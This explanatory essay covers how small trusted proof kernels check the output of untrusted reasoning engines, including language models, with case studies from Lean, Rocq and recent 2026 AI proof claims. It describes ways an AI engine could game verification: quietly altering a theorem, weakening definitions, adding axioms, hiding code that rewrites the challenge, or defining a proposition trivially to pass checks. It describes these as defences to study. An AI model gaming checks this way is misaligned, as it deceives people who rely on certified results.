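# Proof-checked interfaces for replaceable reasoning engines: trusted kernels, recorded abstentions and audit ledgers

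## How an untrusted engine and a trusted checker divide the work

A proof-checked interface lets people use the output of a reasoning program without trusting the program. The reasoning program, which can be large and opaque, searches for a proof. A second program, small enough for a person to read in full, checks each step, and the proof is accepted only if it passes. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq, in which people write mathematics for a computer to check, already work roughly like this. The idea has a new use now that language models write proofs. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) describe the models' typical mistakes as small ones, such as a missing side condition or a lemma that does not follow, in text that still looks correct. A program that compares symbols catches such mistakes, which a human referee can easily miss.

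### The parts in order

The work begins with a *formal statement*, a claim written in a logical language with a fixed meaning so that a program can check a proof of it. Someone has to translate the claim from English into that language, and no later step can verify that the translation matches the intended meaning.

The *engine* takes the statement and searches for a proof. It may be a language model, an automated solver or a combination, and nobody needs to know how it works. If the search succeeds, the engine outputs a *proof certificate*, the data that allow someone else to check the claim without repeating the search. In many proof assistants, people write a script that the assistant must run to build the proof. An *export* is the finished proof as plain data, which a checker can read without running the code that produced it.

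A *checker* is any program that checks proof certificates. The *kernel* is the checker whose acceptance counts as proof, though cautious users may run other checkers on the same certificate. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system for arithmetic with a 234-line Python kernel. The system prints "QED" only if the kernel returns true on three inputs: an empty list of assumptions, the certificate, and the statement that opened the session. The session keeps its own copy of that statement because a faulty engine could otherwise submit a valid proof of an easier formula. The designers had reason to be careful, since a 2026 audit of a sibling system, Lambda Lab, found that it could report a false QED for Peirce's law, which constructive logic cannot prove. Four defects combined to cause this, but the basic mistake was to trust the proof-building layer's own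 report that it had succeeded.

The engine's run can end in an accepted proof, an accepted refutation (a proof that the statement is false), or neither. The last case is an *abstention*, which also belongs in the record, although it leaves open whether the statement is true. A checker *declines* a certificate that it cannot process, perhaps because it does not support the format, and *rejects* one in which it finds a step that breaks the rules.

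The statement and outcome then go into a *ledger*, an append-only record in which readers can detect later changes, usually because each entry contains a digest of the previous one. An entry marked "accepted" is still only a claim that the kernel ran. *Attestation* supports that claim. It is evidence, usually signed, that certain data came from a named source or that a certain program ran on certain input.

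One recent project has already run most of this chain. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing five AI agents for five weeks on work whose mathematical claims all had to pass Lean's kernel. Hickey reviewed statements and designs, but no human reviewed the proofs. An agent that used up its budget had to stop and report its failure. Errors were recorded in an append-only ledger, whose numbering reached 256 between 7 and 20 July 2026. Hickey counts no incorrect proofs in the record, as a working kernel should guarantee. The kernel and the agents' cross-checks caught other errors, including claims with the wrong scope, stale citations and mistakes in the statements. Hickey is a formal-methods specialist reporting on his own project, so this is better evidence that the arrangement can work than that it would work for someone else.

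### Why checking is easier than finding

At every step of a search, the engine has to choose a rule and the facts to apply it to, and it may need an intermediate lemma that nobody has ever stated. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* calls the automatic production of proofs for all provable theorems a very hard task, though it says the task is sometimes easy in limited areas. The checker makes no such choices, because each line of the certificate names its rule and premises. It confirms that applying the rule to those premises gives that line.

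A kernel is *sound* if it accepts a certificate only when the statement follows from the axioms. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A proof system is *complete* if every statement that follows from the axioms has a proof in it, and an engine is complete if it eventually finds one. Unsoundness is much more serious than incompleteness. An incomplete engine leaves abstentions in the ledger, which a better engine may later clear, but an unsound kernel leaves falsehoods there, and in ordinary logic one contradiction is enough to prove anything. Some abstentions are permanent, since by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no consistent system of axioms that a program can list proves every truth of arithmetic.

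The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true: kernel, axioms, definitions, parser, compiler and hardware. It tends to include more than its designers first list. Kommuru and colleagues first count the kernel, the certificate checker and the store of accepted proofs as trusted, and leave out the language model and the solvers. Later in the paper they add the layer that translates problems into the solvers' format, warning that such layers are a common source of subtle unsoundness. Definitions can also be unsound. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon recalls that the first rules for adding definitions to HOL, a proof assistant he built for hardware, seemed obviously correct. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a definition made under those rules could introduce a contradiction.

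### Three clauses, two engines

Let p and q be propositions, each either true or false, and take three clauses:

1. p or q
2. not p or q
3. not q

The formal statement is that the three clauses cannot all be true. The certificates use one rule, *resolution*, which takes a clause containing a letter and another containing its negation, removes the letter and its negation, and joins what remains into a new clause. The rule is sound because either the letter or its negation is false, so if both original clauses are true, something in the remainder must be true. When nothing remains, the result is the *empty clause*, which no assignment of truth values can satisfy, so deriving it shows that the starting clauses conflict.

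| Line | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | q, from 1 and 2, striking p | p, from 1 and 3, striking q |
| 5 | empty clause, from 4 and 3, striking q | not p, from 2 and 3, striking q |
| 6 | | empty clause, from 4 and 5, striking p |

For engine A's line 4, the kernel looks up clauses 1 and 2 and confirms that one contains p and the other not p. It removes both, simplifies the remaining "q or q" to q, and confirms that this matches the submitted line. Line 5 leaves no literals, which also matches the certificate, so the kernel accepts the proof. Engine B's proof is longer, and the kernel accepts it too. The two certificates differ, but the statement and the verdict in the ledger are the same, so an operator who replaces engine A with engine B has no reason to change the entry.

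Now suppose engine C submits a one-line certificate that gives the empty clause as the result of striking p from clauses 1 and 2. The kernel does the same computation, gets q instead of the empty clause, and rejects the certificate. The rejection is right even though the other two certificates establish that engine C's conclusion is true. Clauses 1 and 2 are both true whenever q is true, so a kernel that accepted this step would also "prove" a conflict between two compatible clauses. If engine C can't submit a certificate that passes the check, its run ends in an abstention.

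Without clause 3, the claim of conflict would be false. An engine could refute it by submitting the assignment "q is true", which the kernel would check by substitution.

With two letters there are only four assignments, and anyone could try them all. With a hundred letters there are about 10^30, but a certificate may still fit on a page if a short one exists. Checking a certificate is mechanical but not always fast. For some families of clauses, even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially, and Kommuru and colleagues note that for some goals checking the certificate can dominate the running time.

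### Where the idea came from

N.G. de Bruijn began thinking about a formal checker for mathematical proofs around 1967. In *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) call the resulting system, Automath, the first theorem prover that actually worked. An Automath text is a "book" that grows line by line, and each new line must be correct given the lines before it. Each line makes an assumption, gives a definition or postulates something as primitive, so a reader can identify exactly what the book accepts without proof. The Automath version of Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook on the foundations of analysis, has more than a thousand lines, of which 26 are primitive.

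Under the *de Bruijn criterion*, as Paulson (2022) explains it in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, the system stores the low-level proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that this program should be simple because, if every tool needs another tool to check it, the regress has to stop somewhere.

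Robin Milner arrived at a similar split after first writing an automatic prover at Swansea. In words that Gordon (2015) quotes in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, he "became shattered with the difficulty of doing anything interesting in that direction". His next system, Stanford LCF of 1972, let a person guide the proof, but it kept every proof in about one megabyte of memory, which large proofs could exhaust. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type, and the programming language let only the functions for the inference rules create values of that type. Users could write any search procedure they liked, and even a wrong one could not produce a theorem that the rules didn't justify. The system could also save memory by discarding each step after performing it. But this leaves an outsider reading a public ledger with no certificate to check, only the option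 of rerunning the whole session, so records meant to outlast the engine use de Bruijn's version.

In the late 1990s George Necula's *proof-carrying code* applied the same division of work to software from untrusted suppliers. A host computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must stay within its own memory. The supplier sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the code, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler. *Certifying algorithms*, which McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer surveyed in 2011, apply the idea to everyday computation by returning each answer with a witness that a simple checker can verify. For example, a program that tests whether a network splits into two groups, with every link running between them, returns either the split or a loop with an odd number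 of links, which makes a split impossible.

AI safety researchers want this arrangement because testing can expose failures in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They ask for a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They think people would then need to understand only the verifier's code, which could be a few hundred lines long. Most of the difficulty, and I think especially the difficulty critics raise, lies in "relative to the model", because a guarantee about a household robot needs a theory of the outside world, unlike a guarantee about three clauses. The related British programme, listed at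 £59m on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, has changed course. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving too fast for a dedicated machine-learning team to be much use. His successor, Ammann, reports in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18m has moved from machine learning to tools for proof and modelling. She also thinks timely international agreement is less likely than before on a "gatekeeper", a verified channel through which all powerful AI would have to deploy. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

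### What the design trades

Any such system has to trade off three properties: the size of the trusted base, the strength of the attestation and the ease of replacing the engine. Suppose a fourth engine treats the three clauses as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. They become p + q ≥ 1, (1 − p) + q ≥ 1 and 1 − q ≥ 1. Adding the first two to twice the third gives 3 ≥ 4, which is false. This one-line proof is correct, but a kernel that supports only resolution has to decline it. The operator can extend the kernel to add inequalities, which makes the new engine easy to plug in but enlarges the trusted base. Alternatively, someone can write a translator from sums into resolution steps. The translator doesn't have to be trusted, because the kernel checks its output, but each new kind of engine may need its own translator, and the certificates can become far longer.

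Attestation involves a similar choice. Ammann points out that a party who did not carry out the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question. Publishing the certificate so that readers can run the kernel themselves gives them the strongest evidence that the proof checks, without relying on anyone's signature. This fails when the certificate is enormous or contains secrets. A signature from the machine that did the checking avoids the problem, but it adds the signing key, the hardware and whoever controls them to the trusted base. An operator can also attest which version of which model found the proof. That helps an auditor trace a fault, but every change of engine then requires new credentials, even though the verdict does not depend on which engine found the proof.

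## Fixing the statement before the engine starts

A kernel has no access to the original English question, so it can accept a correct proof that answers the wrong question.

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is one way to write it in Lean:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : n > 2) (even : ∃ k, n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by
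  sorry
```

ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, ∃ for "there is" and ∧ for "and". The hypothesis `big` requires n to be greater than 2, and `even` requires it to be twice some k. The last word, `sorry`, is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Suppose the translator types ∀ ("for every") in place of the first ∃. Then n has to equal 2k for every k, including k = 0, so n must be 0 and also greater than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is true whatever it concludes about n (logicians call it vacuous). An engine could prove this mistranslation of Goldbach's conjecture in a couple of lines.

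A mistake can also be in a definition the theorem uses. Suppose that instead of using the library's `Nat.Prime`, the file defines a prime as a number above 1 whose every divisor is either 1 or *at most* the number itself. The author meant *equal to* the number itself. No divisor of a positive number exceeds it, so every number above 1 counts as prime, and n = 2 + (n − 2) proves the theorem. The theorem still reads like Goldbach's conjecture, so only someone who looks up the definition will notice the mistake.

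Careful people make such slips too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one from Flyspeck, the project that formally verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Hales bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. His constant c may depend on the packing, but the intended statement needs one constant for all packings. Scharf pointed this out in 2017, three years after the project finished. The error matters little because c/r still tends to zero for any single packing as r grows, but a kernel could not have detected it.

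A cleverer program could not take over the whole job either. To compare a formal statement with an English question, the program would need a formal version of the question, and then somebody would have to check that version against the English. Kallel and El Louadi call this the grounding regress, and they take the argument from a 1988 paper by the philosopher James Fetzer. The regress always ends with a person judging that some formal text means what people intended.

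### From challenge file to verdict

The usual defence is to settle the statement first and then give the engine no way to change it.

1. A person writes the statement in a *challenge file*, taking definitions from a trusted library where it has them, and puts `sorry` where the proof should go.
2. Someone who knows the subject reads the file, including every definition that the library does not supply.
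3. The engine returns a separate solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.
4. A comparison tool confirms that both files state the same theorem and that every definition behind it is the same.
5. An *axiom audit* lists what the proof assumes without proof, and the solution fails if the list contains anything unapproved.
6. The kernel checks the proof.

Lean's *Comparator* automates the last three steps. The organisation that develops Lean built it for competitions in which language models submit proofs, so it is designed for submissions that may be hostile. The user lists the theorems and the permitted axioms in a short configuration file. Comparator then compiles the challenge file and the solution in a sandbox, which limits what their code can alter on the machine, and exports each result as plain data. Next it checks that the solution contains an identical copy of every declaration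 used in the challenge theorem's statement. If an engine had used a looser definition of "prime" in the Goldbach file, the solution would fail this check. After the axiom audit, Comparator replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, optionally, through a second kernel, nanoda.

Compiling a Lean file can run code hidden in it, and that code could rewrite the challenge. Lean's developers therefore warn users not to compile the solution before Comparator does. Users also have to trust the sandbox, at least one of the kernels and the libraries that the challenge imports.

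Lean proofs commonly rest on three axioms, and Comparator's sample configuration permits exactly these. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician group related objects and treat each group as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to contain one. Ordinary mathematics uses all three. Lean compiles a file that uses `sorry` in place of a proof, but it gives a warning and records that the result depends on a special axiom. That axiom is not one of the permitted three, so an unfinished proof fails the audit.

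The audit would miss both Goldbach mistakes, though. An impossible hypothesis is part of the theorem, so it never appears on the list of axioms, and neither does a bad definition. Comparator would also pass both files if the mistake was already in the challenge file, because it guarantees only that the engine proved what that file states.

Challenges that leave a definition for the engine to fill in are easy to game. Lean's developers give the example of a file in which the engine must define a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but an engine can define the proposition as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, prove the equivalence in one step and pass every automatic check. For such files the developers require a further reviewer, possibly a human one.

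### Checking that only the proof changed

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) solve the same problem differently in *ProsaBuddy*. Their engine is a group of language-model agents that use Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq, to prove lemmas about whether real-time computer systems meet their deadlines. The researchers didn't consider successful compilation sufficient, because an agent might quietly change the theorem, weaken a definition or add an axiom.

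Here the agent edits the original file, and the system keeps a copy from before it started. The libraries are read-only. When the agent submits its work, a separate process first compiles the file and checks that no goal is unfinished. Then it extracts the syntax tree, a structured version of the source text, and checks the commands inside the proof. It allows commands that advance the proof or display information, and forbids those that could declare an axiom, start another theorem or change the notation. Finally, it compares the syntax trees of the saved copy and the submitted file outside the proof. The only change it permits there is an import, at the top of the file, from Prosa or MathComp, the two libraries the designers trust.

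Comparing source text can miss a change in meaning, because the same text can mean different things in different contexts. A new import could in principle change what a symbol in the lemma refers to, and Liu and colleagues assume that imports from their two libraries do not. Comparator avoids this problem because it compares declarations after Lean has interpreted the source text.

The system therefore has many trusted parts: the Rocq kernel and compiler, the permitted proof commands, the two libraries, the plugin that extracts the syntax tree, and the audit script. Liu and colleagues say that a bug in any of them might let an invalid proof through even if the kernel is sound, and that nobody has yet formally verified the audit. Their engine proved 17 of 24 test lemmas from published research. People had translated all 24 into Rocq by hand, so the experiment did not test translation.

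### Ten results and 218 local definitions

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results in mathematics and computer science. Kallel and El Louadi examined the files and found the engineering nearly exemplary. The proofs contain no `sorry` and use only the three standard axioms. OpenAI had put the statements in twelve challenge files and included settings for running Comparator with a second kernel.

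The proofs take up about 20.6 MB and the challenge files 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. A reader who trusts the kernels can skip the proofs and read only the challenge files. The longest challenge file is under 11 KB. The file for the most disputed result, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, has 223 lines.

Those 55.6 KB are hard to read, however. The twelve files introduce 218 local definitions to support 38 theorem statements. One file defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. The Connes file has 22 local definitions, including several technical notions from operator algebras. Many people have used the definitions in Lean's shared mathematical library, and some of them would have noticed a mistake, but a local definition may have had no users. Somebody therefore needs to compare each of the 218 with its standard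 meaning. For the Connes file, this person must know operator algebras, read Lean fluently and have several days for the work. According to OpenAI's metadata, an agent did the review.

One definition in that file is an example of what the reader would look for. It defines a property of a group in terms of all the ways the group can act on certain spaces, but only includes spaces in the same "universe" as the group. (Lean sorts its types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes.) Mathematicians state the property without that limit. The limit may make no difference, and Kallel and El Louadi don't call it an error, but the kernel would not flag it either way.

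Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that the groups in the Connes proof lack a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, which appeared to be machine-written. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and reported what they mean. They conclude that cheap proof checking leaves the community without enough adjudication, by which they mean expert judgement on whether a certified statement means what its authors claim. An engine can produce another certified claim for under two thousand dollars, but the number of people able to read it stays about the same.

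I think the shortage is real, but this dispute is an odd example of it. Kallel and El Louadi themselves say that the file states the contested property explicitly and defines it in the standard way. If the kernel accepted the proof, the constructed group has the property, however doubtful the argument looks to a reader. A critic would have to find a fault in a definition or in the kernel. They also admit that their evidence is thin. They compare two releases from one company, and a label in the metadata cannot prove that no human ever read the statements.

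### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The same question soon came up over a far more famous problem, whether smooth motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that smooth motion can break down. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, describes 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and says that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the text in full.

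The check itself seems to have been sound. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that outsiders ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. He is not neutral, but anyone with the files can repeat the checks. People then argued instead about exactly what statement had been proved.

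Clay's official text gives four versions of the Navier-Stokes problem. Versions A and B say that smooth solutions always exist without an outside force, the first in unbounded space and the second in a space that repeats periodically. Versions C and D say that solutions can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company claims C and D. Clay's text permits such a force, though some readers may feel that this makes the question easier than one about a fluid left to itself.

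Whether the Lean theorem states C and D is a separate question. Every condition in Clay's text needs a counterpart in Lean, including how fast the force must decay at large distances. By 20 September, Gamburd had found no outside confirmation that the two statements match. Clay had only contemplated announcing that the problem had "apparently been settled".

In October the debate shifted again, to whether the written paper and the Lean code contain the same proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that they do not. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. The written paper also bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of how much two solutions differ, while the Lean code adds a second measure and proves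 its bound by a different argument.

An engine that has to produce something the kernel accepts can repair or replace a bad argument. In one small example, researchers gave a chatbot a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the new translation.

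Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean theorem is proved and take no position on whether the written proof is correct. A ledger entry that records only the formal statement and the verdict therefore needs no change because of their finding. The finding matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma with four extra derivatives, because the Lean code does not certify that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. This limits methods meant to work for every text, but it does not prevent a specialist from settling what one page means.

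In November, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen believes the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen's opinion is useful outside evidence about the statement, but weaker evidence than a published audit of each definition would be.

A new claim may make the complaint about forcing irrelevant. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming breakdown with no outside force. Zero is a smooth force, so such a result would be stronger than a forced one in the same setting. But five days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement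 correctly expressed the problem. The team had also not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

### What each remedy misses

Expert review is the only remedy that directly compares the formal statement with the intended question, and it can work even if no reviewer fully understands the proof. When OpenAI claimed in October to have proved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, it convened five outside physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Fifteen days after the announcement, they said they were satisfied. Few results will attract five such readers, and the company making the claim chose these. Experts also overlook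 things, as the Flyspeck constant shows.

Library definitions leave the expert less to read, and Kallel and El Louadi recommend using them wherever they exist. If an engine has already written its own version of a definition, it could prove the two equivalent, and the kernel could check the proof. But new research often needs notions that the library lacks, and some library conventions surprise newcomers. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and 3 − 5 is 0 when both are natural numbers. Correct definitions can also be combined into a bad statement. The vacuous version of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, uses the library's own definition of a prime.

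Testing a statement's consequences would catch both Goldbach mistakes with little effort. A formalizer can ask the engine to prove that 7 is prime and 4 is not, which is impossible under the loose definition. For the vacuous version, the formalizer can ask for a proof that at least one number satisfies all the hypotheses. The engine can write these proofs and the kernel can check them, but a person has to think of the tests. A definition that gives the right answer on every small case may still be wrong for the infinite groups that the theorem is about.

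Several people can also formalize the same question independently and then try to prove their versions equivalent. This comparison has to happen before either version is proved, or else match the definitions one by one. Once the engine has proved both statements, they are automatically equivalent, because in logic any two true statements imply each other. The Goldbach version with the loose definition of "prime" would be equivalent in this sense to 2 + 2 = 4. Two translators who share a misunderstanding, or who use the same language model, may also agree on the same wrong statement.

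Kallel and El Louadi propose making the reading of statements a named and, where possible, paid job, and giving each result a level of assurance. At the lowest level, a kernel has accepted the proof. The second level also requires the statements to be in separate files ready for audit. The third requires a named expert to have audited the statement, and the highest adds a published argument that it matches the informal question. They put OpenAI's August release at the second level. An expert could move one of its results to the third by reading the challenge file, without rerunning the engine.

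## Choosing the proof format and the kernel

Once the statement is settled, the operator must decide which proof format the engine will use and which program will check the proof. Each choice limits the other. A small checker is enough if the engine spells out every step, but if the engine leaves gaps, the checker has to fill them, and people then have to trust a larger program.

### What the engine can hand over

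*What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016) defines a formal proof as a complete tree of rule applications. Stored proof files represent such a tree, and some include much more of it than others.

A *proof object* records the whole proof tree. In Lean and Rocq it is a long expression that gives the rule and inputs for each step. One object can run to several megabytes, and Paulson says that proofs have grown as fast as computer memories, so people still run out of memory. The kernel reads the object once, but a single step may require a long calculation. A reader needs to trust the kernel and the logic, but not the software that produced the object.

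A *script* is the list of commands that a person or a language model wrote, such as "use induction on n, then simplify", and it may be only a few lines long. To check it, a reader has to run it in the right version of the proof assistant, which repeats any search the commands call for. One advantage of scripts over proof objects is that people can read them. Paulson wants them to be as legible as possible, partly because an unexpected turn in a proof can reveal a wrong definition.

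A *solver trace* is the log of an automatic search. The commonest traces come from SAT solvers, programs that look for truth values satisfying a list of clauses. Take the three clauses from the first section: p or q, not p or q, not q. Solvers write p as 1 and q as 2, use a minus sign for "not" and end each clause with 0, so the clauses become `1 2 0`, `-1 2 0` and `-2 0`. Suppose the solver works out that q must be true. In DRAT, a widely used trace format, it records this as

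```
2 0
```

The line contains only the new clause, q, without a justification. The checker assumes that q is false. Clause 1 then forces p to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so q must be true. In a real trace, the checker has to find the two useful clauses among perhaps millions, which requires clever indexing code that must also be trusted.

LRAT adds the missing directions:

```
4 2 0 1 2 0
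```

The 4 is the new clause's number, `2 0` is the clause q as before, and `1 2 0` means that the checker should use clause 1 and then clause 2. The file is longer, but the checker only looks up the clauses it needs. Commonly, an untrusted program converts DRAT into LRAT and a small trusted checker reads the result. In both formats, a solver may also add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, as long as the addition cannot make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable. The trace can still show that no solution exists, but not every line in it can be reused as a lemma. Someone also has to check the translation of the original question into clauses.

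Traces can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule used solvers on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a² + b² = c². MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021) mentions the headline about the 200-terabyte proof. A ledger can hold a digest of such a file, but few readers could download it.

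A *sketch* gives the plan of a proof and leaves the details to the checker. In Kommuru and colleagues' ProofSketcher, a language model labels each part of the plan as a rewrite, a case split, an induction or a contradiction, and marks the parts it has not proved. The kernel turns each label into a fixed set of smaller goals. For example, to prove that x is never greater than its absolute value, a sketch might split on whether x is at least zero. The kernel then creates one goal that assumes x ≥ 0 and another that assumes x < 0. It proves each goal with its own rules or sends it to an outside solver, which must return a certificate. If a goal fails, the model receives a short report, such as "missing lemma", and edits only that part of the plan. The kernel reuses its stored results for the rest. After a set number of repairs, the system rejects the theorem, but a ledger should record this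 outcome as an abstention.

Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher solved 92.21% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, against 88.93% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. On ProofNet, whose problems come from informal mathematics, the figures were 44.62% and 37.10%. The comparison is hard to interpret because it depends a good deal on how the miniF2F problems were translated from Lean into ProofSketcher's logic. The paper describes that logic as first-order logic with equality and linear integer arithmetic, which does not cover the product of two unknowns.

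| What the engine hands over | Size | Work for the checker | Code to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof object | Often megabytes | One pass, plus any calculation inside a step | Kernel |
| Script | Often a few lines | Rerun the commands and any search they start | Kernel and the proof assistant running around it |
| DRAT trace | Up to terabytes | Find the useful clauses for each line | Checker with fast indexing |
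| LRAT trace | Larger than the DRAT trace | Look up the listed clauses | Small checker |
| Sketch | Short | Expand the plan and prove the gaps | Kernel with its own proof rules, certificate checker, translator and store of results |

The last row need not be as bad as it looks, because ProofSketcher's kernel outputs a full proof object. An operator could treat the whole system as an engine and pass that proof object to a smaller checker.

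### A protected theorem type or a stored proof

In Milner's LCF design, the trusted function for one rule might take two theorems, check that one has the form "A implies B" and the other is A, and return B as a new theorem. If the forms don't match, it returns nothing. The new theorem contains no record of how it was derived.

In the other design, a proof is ordinary data, so anyone can write down an incorrect one. Peano Lab, the teaching system from the first section, has a data type for each rule. For example, `ImpIntro(body)` represents a proof of an implication. Creating it does not prove the implication, because the checker accepts it for the goal "A implies B" only if `body` passes as a proof of B with A as an extra assumption. Likewise, an induction proof passes only if it proves the case for zero and the step from each number to the next. The checker usually has the goal already,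 so the certificate does not have to repeat it at every node.

A wrong rule breaks either design. Substitution is a good place to look for one because it seems easy. For every whole number x, there is a y different from x. If a kernel simply replaces x with y, it derives the false statement that there is a y different from y. This error, called variable capture, confuses the substituted y with the y already in the statement. Peano Lab's tests include attempts at variable capture, forged goals and altered induction steps.

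The programming language can be a weakness too. Python lets a programmer define an object that compares equal to anything, so Peano Lab's checker accepts only the exact original types. An LCF kernel depends on its language even more, because the language's type system stops users from forging theorems. HOL Light, a small LCF-style system, runs in OCaml, which has unsafe features that can bypass that protection.

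Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, argues that Lean and Rocq don't need to keep proof objects. Both systems treat any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Without this rule, division would need a third input, a proof that the divisor is not zero, and x/y could change with the proof. But if nothing can depend on which proof is used, storing the proof seems pointless, and Milner's protected type gives the same assurance with less memory.

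An anonymous commenter, nrds, replied that Paulson had misunderstood Lean, and that it makes the same memory saving as LCF rather than keeping one giant object with every definition unfolded. The correction about memory is fair, since a later proof can cite a finished theorem by name. Whether to store proofs is still an open question, because anyone who wants to run a second checker, as Comparator can, needs the proof object. An LCF system can record its steps for the same purpose. One reader in a Hacker News discussion said HOL Light has proof objects so that another prover, such as Isabelle, could run them.

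### How much belongs in the kernel

Paulson returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. He was responding to a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers) that Lean's kernel had accepted because of a bug. Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, said he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He objected to the design, arguing that only systems with proof objects seem to need to put everything into the kernel.

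"Everything" here mostly means inductive types and evaluation. An *inductive type* is a collection defined by the ways of building its members. The natural numbers, for example, are zero and every number reached by repeatedly adding one. Lean's kernel accepts such definitions directly, works out the matching rules for induction and recursion, and can run recursive functions. HOL Light's kernel does none of this. As a reader explained in the Hacker News discussion, about the only calculation built into it is applying a function to its argument. Users have to construct recursive functions from simpler logic, outside the kernel, and derive each step of a calculation as a theorem.

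Lean's history gives Paulson some support. Mario Carneiro describes lean4lean, a second Lean checker he wrote, in *Lean4Lean* (2024). According to the paper, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended that kernel to make it faster, adding large-number arithmetic, direct support for more complicated inductive types and a quicker way to take a component out of a structure. *Lean4Lean* says they introduced some soundness bugs in the process.

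Several readers defended the larger kernel by pointing out that Rocq's users, and presumably Lean's, want their definitions to be programs that run, while HOL Light only has to deliver theorems. Another reader objected that something has to do all that logic, whatever one calls it. That is true, but it misses Paulson's point, which is that a mistake in the code for recursive functions makes a construction fail in HOL Light but can let a false theorem pass in Lean's kernel.

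The closest thing to an answer from Lean's side is *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thinks people exaggerated the worry about *nested* inductive types, the part of the kernel at fault in the Collatz case. An example of a nested type is a tree in which every node holds a list of trees. The kernel handles it by creating a special type for those lists and defining trees and lists together. Breitner always found this theory plausible, and blames the "hairy bookkeeping" of the code that implements it. He also mentions an official project to simplify Lean's logic so that checkers are easier to write.

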